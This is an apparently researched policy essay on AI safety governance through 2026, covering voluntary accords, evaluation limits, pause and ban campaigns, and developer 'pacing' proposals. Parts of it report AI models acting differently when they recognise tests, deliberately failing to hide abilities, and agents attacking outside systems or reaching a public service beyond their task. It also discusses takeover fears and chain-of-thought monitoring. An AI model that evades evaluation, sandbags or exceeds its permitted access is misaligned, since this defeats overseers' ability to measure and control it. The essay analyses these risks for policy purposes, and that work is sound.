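President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems found.

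Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up its terms more sceptically in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

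The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended. This helps when a company neglects well-designed controls, but much less when the controls were too weak to begin with, since an auditor could truthfully report that a poor filter works as intended. The reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports also judge the company's reasoning and may recommend ways to reduce the risk.

The accord could still matter if its standards become demanding. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Even if the companies meet the deadlines they agreed to in December, an auditor who finds a serious fault will have to rely on the company's board to correct it.

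### Does measurement restrain anyone?

Campaigners for stricter rules object that testing measures a danger but does not reduce it. Anthropic's experience partly supports them. Its tests became least conclusive as its models approached the thresholds, and the company then dropped the pledge that made those thresholds binding.

The tests changed what Anthropic did. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards although it wasn't certain they were necessary, and it credits the policy with making it develop better classifiers. Anthropic had made no binding pledge to pause, but it delayed training a powerful model in 2026 because of security concerns, according to its investor prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). These examples show that evaluation can restrain a developer that is willing to slow down, but we can't learn much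 from them about one that isn't.

Attaching stronger consequences to evaluations would restrain developers more, but it could also make developers' own tests less reliable. Williams and Freund report that under the old policy Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. A developer can act on this incentive without falsifying anything, by interpreting an ambiguous result generously or putting off a difficult test. So if a test determines whether a company may release a product, someone outside the company should run it.

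In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended third-party evaluation for California, along with safe harbours, which are legal protections for outsiders who test models in good faith. They also said that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. Independent testers have less reason than developers to bias their conclusions, but weaknesses in the tests still affect their results.

### What a test can miss

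Tests of AI models saturate quickly, meaning that the best models soon score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. In 2024 the best models could barely complete AISI's beginner-level cyber tasks. About a month after its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. AISI had already warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy, and planned to build defended ones.

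A saturated test can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not how much more dangerous the next model is. The improvement also came from an update, not a new model, so a rule requiring tests only at a model's first release would have missed it.

"Cooling Tower" also shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had not completed it, but AISI cautioned that this didn't prove the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI also found that performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might succeed.

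Repetition gives an attacker another advantage. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails ten tests in a row is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

The testers could easily see no successes at all. An attacker who can try 50 times, however, would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

More attempts help the testers too, but they don't help if the tasks leave out the method that an attacker would use.

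Passing a test also means less once a developer has trained towards it. If a company keeps adjusting a model's training until a version passes the same evaluations, the version it releases will always pass them. The training may have removed the underlying fault, or only the signs of it that the tests can detect. A test the developer has never seen would help to show which.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that this may be more common than the company believes. Such behaviour affects tests of a model's intentions most, because a model with bad intentions would have reason to behave well during them. Success at a difficult task is stronger evidence because a model can't fake an ability it lacks, although it could hide an ability by failing on purpose.

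Anthropic partly accepts these objections in its current policy. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models are safe, with test results as only part of the evidence. It also thinks third parties should decide which arguments are adequate, probably under national regulation. If those third parties could also hold back a model until its developer satisfied them, they would be a licensing authority.

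## What did the campaigns for a pause ask for?

Campaigners for a pause wanted developers to stop training larger models immediately, without waiting for a test to show that a model was dangerous. Developers could resume once there was good reason to think that doing so was safe. Since 2023 campaigners have disagreed about how long that would take, who would decide, and whether anyone should ever build a superintelligence.

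### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories did not help draft it.

The letter called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other research could continue, and companies could keep selling their existing models. The demand affected only the handful of companies that could train such a system in 2023.

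"More powerful than GPT-4" was hard to apply as a limit. OpenAI had not published the model's size or training compute, so a competitor couldn't tell when it was about to exceed it. A few days later, the institute answered that most researchers considered training compute a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure.

The letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", but gave no method of checking compliance. Inspectors would have needed a way to track large pools of computing power, which the Future of Life Institute requested in a list of institutions that developers and policymakers should start building. A public promise might have been enough for six months, since employees could have exposed a company that broke it.

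The letter called for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies didn't quickly agree to a pause. It didn't specify a deadline, country or legal power for this. A moratorium in the United States would probably have required a new law, which Congress was unlikely to pass within six months.

During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Systems that followed the protocols were to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. Nobody knew how to meet that standard in 2023, so a pause that lasted until somebody did could have gone on for years. But the letter doesn't say that the protocols must be finished before work resumes, so a company could have waited six months, written nothing, and claimed to have complied. This vagueness may have helped attract signatures,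 because people who wanted a short break and those who wanted a long halt could both read the letter as asking for what they wanted.

The other remedies appear in it too. Its list for policymakers included new regulators, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

### Signatures and outcome

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute counted 27,565 by 5 May, and the total later passed 30,000. The first counts were unreliable because the letter had leaked before its planned release and, as the institute admitted, pranksters had added people who never signed. The institute then verified the names at the top of the list.

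No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched an AI company, xAI. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. He also pointed out that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company was following its own schedule and did not promise to wait for anyone's safety protocols. It released GPT-5 in August 2025.

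### From six months to a permanent ban

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that the halt should be worldwide and indefinite, since solving alignment might take decades. Nate Soares, then executive director of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the letter.

The institute had spent two decades on the research that the halt was supposed to make time for. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of that research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a halt to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggested that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They set the limit far below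 the tens of thousands of chips used in a frontier training run because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need once the algorithms improve.

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. The group wants a treaty and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers could train a powerful general model only if they could guarantee its safety, and could release it only if tests found no dangerous abilities. Meindertsma cited as precedents the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons. Both treaties worked reasonably well, but the chemical companies had substitutes to sell and few armies thought they needed blinding lasers. Governments expect far more from advanced AI, so they would give up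 more by restricting it.

Stop AI, which activists formed in California in 2024, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever people can do. Some of its members have been jailed after blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices to press this demand.

The Future of Life Institute itself moved towards a ban in October 2025. In a new statement, it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton signed the statement, although he had not signed the 2023 letter.

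The new demand was narrower than the old one in that it allowed a company to train a successor to GPT-4, or to GPT-5, as long as the company wasn't developing superintelligence. But it had no end date, and it put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead. It also gave the public a veto, so convincing every expert that superintelligence was safe would not be enough. It included no way to decide whether experts agreed or the public approved. Scientists still disagree about whether compute thresholds are useful, and they would presumably find it harder to agree that a superintelligence is controllable.

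| Demand | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| PauseAI, from May 2023 | Training of the most powerful general models | When developers can guarantee safety |
| Stop AI, from 2024 | Development of artificial general intelligence | Never |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from 2024 | Progress towards superintelligence, worldwide | Perhaps after decades of research |
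| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | With scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and work on models above 10²⁵ operations | Never for superintelligence; for the rest, once a new department has its staff and rules |

Legislators have since taken up the idea of a ban. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, is working with lawmakers in several countries on bans like one proposed in Britain. The American version is the most detailed.

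### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and immediately stop work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written clear rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the sponsors define advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more.

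After the pause, the bill would license both AI companies and their models. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill combines four of the five remedies: a moratorium, a compute threshold that determines whom it covers, licensing to replace the moratorium, and evaluation. The department would monitor models for dangerous abilities for as long as they exist. The sponsors' summaries do not mention the fifth remedy, funding for safety research.

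Under this combination, developers could not keep training larger models while officials wrote the licensing standards. But officials could hold up a whole industry by working slowly. The Department of Homeland Security opened within four months of the law that created it, but it took over existing agencies, and federal rules often take more than a year to write.

The pause would also end for a bureaucratic reason. A president who disliked it could end it by filling the department quickly and approving weak rules, whether or not anyone had learned to control the models, while one who wanted it to continue could leave posts empty. The October 2025 statement is vaguer about how a ban would end, but its conditions at least concern safety and public consent.

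The sponsors had difficulty defining superintelligence and changed their definition within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, defined it as any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Frontier models already matched people at many tasks, so this definition might have banned products on sale, and the new agency was supposed to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill as introduced covers systems that *exceed* human performance in most domains, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

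The new wording probably doesn't cover current models, but a regulator would still have to decide which domains count and whether to compare a model with an average person or an expert. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that someone would have to decide when a series of improvements had become unacceptable.

The provisions on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" could matter sooner. Casar described them as a ban on systems that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Under a strict reading, the ban could apply to models already in use. Anthropic could not rule out that its model could help with weapons when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, and researchers have reduced deception in models without eliminating it. Under a milder reading, the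 department, which would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, might let a developer correct a model before banning it.

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a government dissolves a company, though TechRadar describes it as breaking one up.

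Sanders presented the bill partly as a way to make companies keep their word. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, he cites statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or delay development if they could not make it safe. Anthropic had dropped its version of that promise seven months earlier. This supports Sanders's argument that promises are not enough, but it also means the law would have no Anthropic commitment to enforce.

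Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the "most likely outcome" of the present course was an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some campaigners who share this fear did not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

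The moratorium has so far reached the second step of uptake, a bill. The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and neither chamber had passed it by early December. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December, and he plans to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets. The new Democratic majorities may be more receptive, but Trump could still veto a ban.

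### Would rivals abroad carry on?

Critics of a pause most often object that competitors abroad, above all in China, would keep training AI models. The Future of Life Institute answered in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up. Whether that is true depends on how far behind they are. If a rival is nine months behind and keeps its pace, a six-month pause leaves the pausing side three months ahead, while a two-year pause puts the rival fifteen months ahead. As campaigners asked for longer halts, they could no longer give this answer and needed a treaty instead.

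The institute also argued that no one wins by building a system that no one can control. If so, a country has reason to pause even when its rivals don't, because its own system might be the one that causes the disaster, and stopping it could reduce the danger. But this persuades only people who already expect to lose control. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so he evidently expects the winner to stay in charge of it.

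Sanders compares the task to nuclear arms control, in which Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their hostility. The comparison supports a treaty better than the bill's domestic pause. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles together and let inspectors watch, but the bill would have the United States stop first and seek agreements afterwards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

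His allies can answer that the leading country is the one that can safely stop first, and that China would be more likely to believe an offer from a government that had already stopped. Trump himself says America leads "by a lot". However, Chinese open models are only slightly behind American ones, so the United States might have only months to get an agreement.

The heads of leading laboratories have said they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Amodei supported trying to slow down on similar terms. Saying this commits them to little while the condition seems unlikely to be met. If they are sincere, though, the main obstacle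 is that no company can be sure the others have stopped, and a reliable way to check would do more to bring about a pause than another appeal to conscience.

### Can anyone verify a pause?

The United States could verify a pause on large training runs more easily at home than abroad. American inspectors could enter a data centre, examine its records and question its staff. To verify a treaty, governments would need something like the chip-based monitoring that Miotti and Shavit have proposed, and no country has yet built such a system on a large scale.

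Work that doesn't look like a large training run is harder to detect. A developer could promise to train nothing larger and still improve its existing model with fine-tuning or longer reasoning. The same chips can run a model for customers in the morning and train one at night, so inspectors would need to know how the chips were being used as well as how many there were. Stricter campaigners would limit the chips themselves, which would avoid much of this problem but also restrict many harmless uses.

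A ban on superintelligence alone would be the hardest to verify. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and a test could identify one only after someone had built it, when it might already be too late to switch it off. Supporters of a ban therefore need an earlier warning sign. The Sanders–Casar bill has two, the 10²⁵ threshold and the precursor characteristics. Both are imperfect, but without some such proxy, a government enforcing the ban would have to trust developers to recognise what they were about to build.

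### Would progress rebound afterwards?

Developers could make up for lost time when a pause ended. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, and that it now stands at 10²⁶ operations. After *t* years without a pause it will be

10²⁶ × 4ᵗ operations,

which is 2 × 10²⁶ after six months and 4 × 10²⁶ after a year. If developers stop training for six months but keep buying chips, they can go straight from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ when the pause ends. A year after it began, they will be exactly where they would have been anyway. After a three-year pause they could take a single step of 64 times, and researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between. That could be more dangerous than steady progress.

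The calculation assumes that companies would buy as many chips as before. They would probably buy fewer, since investors pay for new data centres partly in the hope of training better models. But chips also earn money by running existing models, and researchers would keep finding better algorithms through small experiments, which the 2023 letter allowed. Some rebound therefore seems likely.

If a government restricted the growth of hardware as well as pausing training, developers would have less unused computing power when the pause ended. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. The government could also require developers to resume training in small steps, testing each model before they trained the next.

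Even with a complete rebound, a pause would give safety researchers six more months to study existing models before stronger ones arrived. How much they could achieve depends on whether they need the newest models. Anthropic thinks they often do, but much of the work on reading a model's internal processes can be done on older models.

### Was six months too short?

The Future of Life Institute conceded that the institutions on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and this concession is the most serious criticism of the six-month figure. The institute hoped that a pause would encourage politicians to act and give companies time to start coordinating. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling.

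The institute's best precedent is the pause in research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments in July 1974 and met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on rules for resuming them. This took about seven months, close to the length of the pause the letter asked for. Official American guidelines followed in 1976.

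But the biologists had advantages that AI developers lacked. Most worked at universities and depended on public grants, so the government could enforce the guidelines by threatening to withdraw the money. They could also make experiments safer by using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. AI developers answered to investors, and nobody had an equivalent of the weakened bacteria. The letter's other examples of restraint, such as human cloning and eugenics, are weaker still, because no large industry depended on them.

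Even if the companies had written no protocols, a short pause would have been valuable because it would have established that competitors could agree to stop and keep the agreement. The letter's failure does not show that such an agreement was impossible, since no company tried.

### Did the letter neglect present harms?

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and other critics said the letter promoted a "futuristic, dystopian sci-fi scenario" while companies were already harming people. Her complaint was awkward for the drafters because the first work their footnotes cited was a paper she had co-written on the risks of language models.

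The Future of Life Institute replied that concern about future risks was compatible with concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and that it had supported laws against such harms. The letter as a whole supports this reply. It mentions propaganda and automation before loss of control, and liability and audits could help people whom existing systems have harmed. But the pause itself would have done almost nothing for them, because it exempted every model already on the market.

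Sanders has since tried to bring the two concerns together. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that in his December speech he listed threats to jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democracy before turning to the future of humanity. This gives more people a reason to support his bill. But its pause covers only models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, so a company could keep using a small, biased program to decide whom to hire.

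## How does a slowdown proposed by developers differ from a pause?

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading developers began asking for a slowdown themselves, which they called pacing. The 2023 letter had asked developers to stop training larger models and agree on safety rules during the break. Pacing lets them keep training, as long as they wait at certain points or first show that their safeguards are good enough. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". How much pacing would slow developers depends on where those points are, which most of the proposals leave open.

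### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

The developers' main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said in June that this had not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 a few days later, by Simon Willison's count. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found a competitor. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international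 effort to develop them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request but pointed out that it concerned future coordination; signing the letter did not oblige anyone to slow down.

Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown now, because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because over the summer OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Other developers, including Anthropic, had had similar but less serious incidents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, misaligned to the same degree, could take control of computers across the internet.

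Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic agreed to admit at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so this step needs the government's permission. The last step is coordination with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. Amodei therefore keeps a pause as a later option, though he considers one infeasible and undesirable at present.

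He also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Using them to study alignment, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good argument against pausing in 2023 for alignment experiments, but a weaker one against the letter's other purpose, giving regulators and auditors time to prepare. They were still short of agreed standards three years later, when the Commerce Department had to judge Fable 5.

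### The November proposals

Three more texts followed within nine days. On 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers who reached a milestone in this work could continue to the next limit. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports one example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers.

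On 30 November Amodei published five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones. The law would also require embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a new model could help build its successor. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) summarises the last principle as safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further.

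A few hours later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They adopted Pachocki's idea of successive thresholds and added a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argued that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it was perfectly aligned. A developer that had solved alignment would still have to stop at this limit, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

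| Text | Who would slow | Trigger | Measure | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | Nobody yet | Not stated | Tools still to be developed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, 12 September | Frontier developers, first in democracies | Capabilities advancing faster than safety work | Evaluators' checks on company practices | Companies at first, later governments | No date |
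| Pachocki for OpenAI, 22 November | All frontier developers | A common limit, not yet set | Perplexity and other measurements | Developers, by their own commitment | When monitoring reaches a milestone |
| Amodei, 30 November | Frontier developers under US law | A much more capable model, or a failed safety requirement | Official or licensed tests | A regulator | After 60 to 90 days for the waiting period; otherwise when the developer meets the requirement |
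| OpenAI, 30 November | All frontier developers | Successive thresholds, not yet set | Perplexity and other evaluations | Not stated | When the developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient |

The thresholds in the November texts are more like a moratorium than the word "pacing" suggests. A developer that reached one before its safeguards were ready would have to stop, possibly for years. The 2023 letter would have stopped developers at the level they had already reached, while these proposals would stop them at a later one. If the first threshold were just ahead of today's models, the two would differ little in practice. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

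The two companies disagree about who should decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI relies on an agreement between developers, while Amodei wants a law. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not explain how it would make or enforce that decision. Representative Greg Casar thought both companies' restraint inadequate and again called for the ban he and Bernie Sanders had proposed.

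### How the waiting period would work

Under Amodei's proposal, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from accelerating. The wait would give people time to study the model before using it to develop the next one.

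A simple calculation shows what the wait is meant to prevent. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build a new model, and each model cuts the time needed for its successor to a third. The successive intervals add up to

120 + 40 + 13.3 + 4.4 + … = 180 days,

so, on paper, the developer would go through an unlimited number of generations in six months. Real training runs take too long for that, but the example shows why a process that speeds itself up could leave no time for tests. If every model has to wait 60 days before it can contribute, each interval grows by 60 days and there can be at most six generations a year. A 90-day wait allows at most four. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days would allow 26, so it would hardly affect a company that builds a new generation every few months.

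The wait limits only the newest model. Researchers and older models could keep working on the successor, and progress might still be fast. A developer could also split one large advance into several updates, each too small to count as "much more capable", unless the law added them together.

Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its own rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides what separates this work from capabilities research. The distinction is hard to make even in good faith, because some projects, like the Stanford optimiser, serve both purposes. An embedded evaluator could review doubtful cases, but would need a definition of exempt work.

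Other countries would be harder to check. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's model for a limit on self-improvement is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. This difference supports starting with domestic rules, which inspectors can enforce from inside the building.

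Freedom Bunker also reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. With no maximum, this power would amount to requiring a license to use a model internally.

### Perplexity and its faults

Pachocki wanted a measure of capability that developers could compare with one another. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, the figure that OpenAI published, measures how little probability the model gave on average to the tokens that actually came next:

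log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and *n* is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would score 0. Perplexity is *e* raised to this score. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as someone choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91 (2.5). OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once its models' log-perplexity fell below 0.8. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki expected more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but did not know what they would be. A limit at 0.70 would therefore stop developers before they reached an unknown danger. This supports having a limit but doesn't explain why it should be 0.70 rather than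 0.72.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute because it usually falls when better algorithms let a developer build a stronger model with the same compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* cites a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, speaking in a personal capacity, for this point. A developer can also measure perplexity during training and stop before it crosses a limit.

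Mint's *Explained* lists four faults that Pachocki admitted. The most serious is that perplexity does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Teaching a model to reason step by step can make it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz found little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress with reasoning models in that time.

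Comparing developers is also difficult because they use different test data and divide text into different tokens. Suppose a model scores 0.80 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 800. Another model predicts the text equally well but divides it into 900 longer tokens, so its score is 800 / 900 ≈ 0.89, close to GPT-4's. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would correct this, but developers would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

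HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft tested its own base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, so a comparison is possible. But outsiders generally can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

The other two faults concern what a score means. Perplexity doesn't measure any task people care about, such as writing safe software or designing a pathogen. Nobody knows the lowest score a model can reach, since some text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger jumps in ability, so evenly spaced limits would become steadily more permissive. OpenAI's statement also doesn't explain how to convert a perplexity score into a distance from human intelligence,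 which its other limit would require.

### What the companies stopped and what they continued

OpenAI had already paused some of its work by then. In August, before it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group, it halted part of the training of its newest models for about two weeks. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, the halt covered reinforcement learning for deployment, a late stage that teaches a model through rewards. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says this hold ended on 28 August, but *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, still described the run as on hold in mid-September.

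In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. In a November statement, OpenAI attributed the pause to "safety and security work" but did not say when it would end or which work continued.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general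 release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker says this pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse.

Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was still running and would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also kept selling its existing models and had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

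Outsiders can't confirm how long the delay was, because only Anthropic knew the original date. Tech Trenches, though very sceptical of the company, accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Six weeks is a quarter of the pause that the 2023 letter requested. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

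### Conviction, commercial interest or competition?

The companies' leaders may simply have changed their minds. The summer's incidents gave them a reason to, and they made some sacrifices. Anthropic gave up time, and OpenAI published figures that help its competitors judge its progress. The employees' letter is probably better evidence of real concern than the essays, since most of its signers do not speak for their companies, though many own shares in them. Altman said limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position" for him. He has changed his public position on regulation several times since 2023, so his current one may not last.

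Critics suspect that the companies want rules that hold back their rivals. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that pacing would protect established companies, the same objection that critics of licensing raised about regulation in 2023. In June, Anthropic wrote that an option to slow or pause would be good for the world. Reece (2026) remarked in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that a company earning billions would keep its revenue during a pause. Anthropic also had investors to impress, as it had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay.

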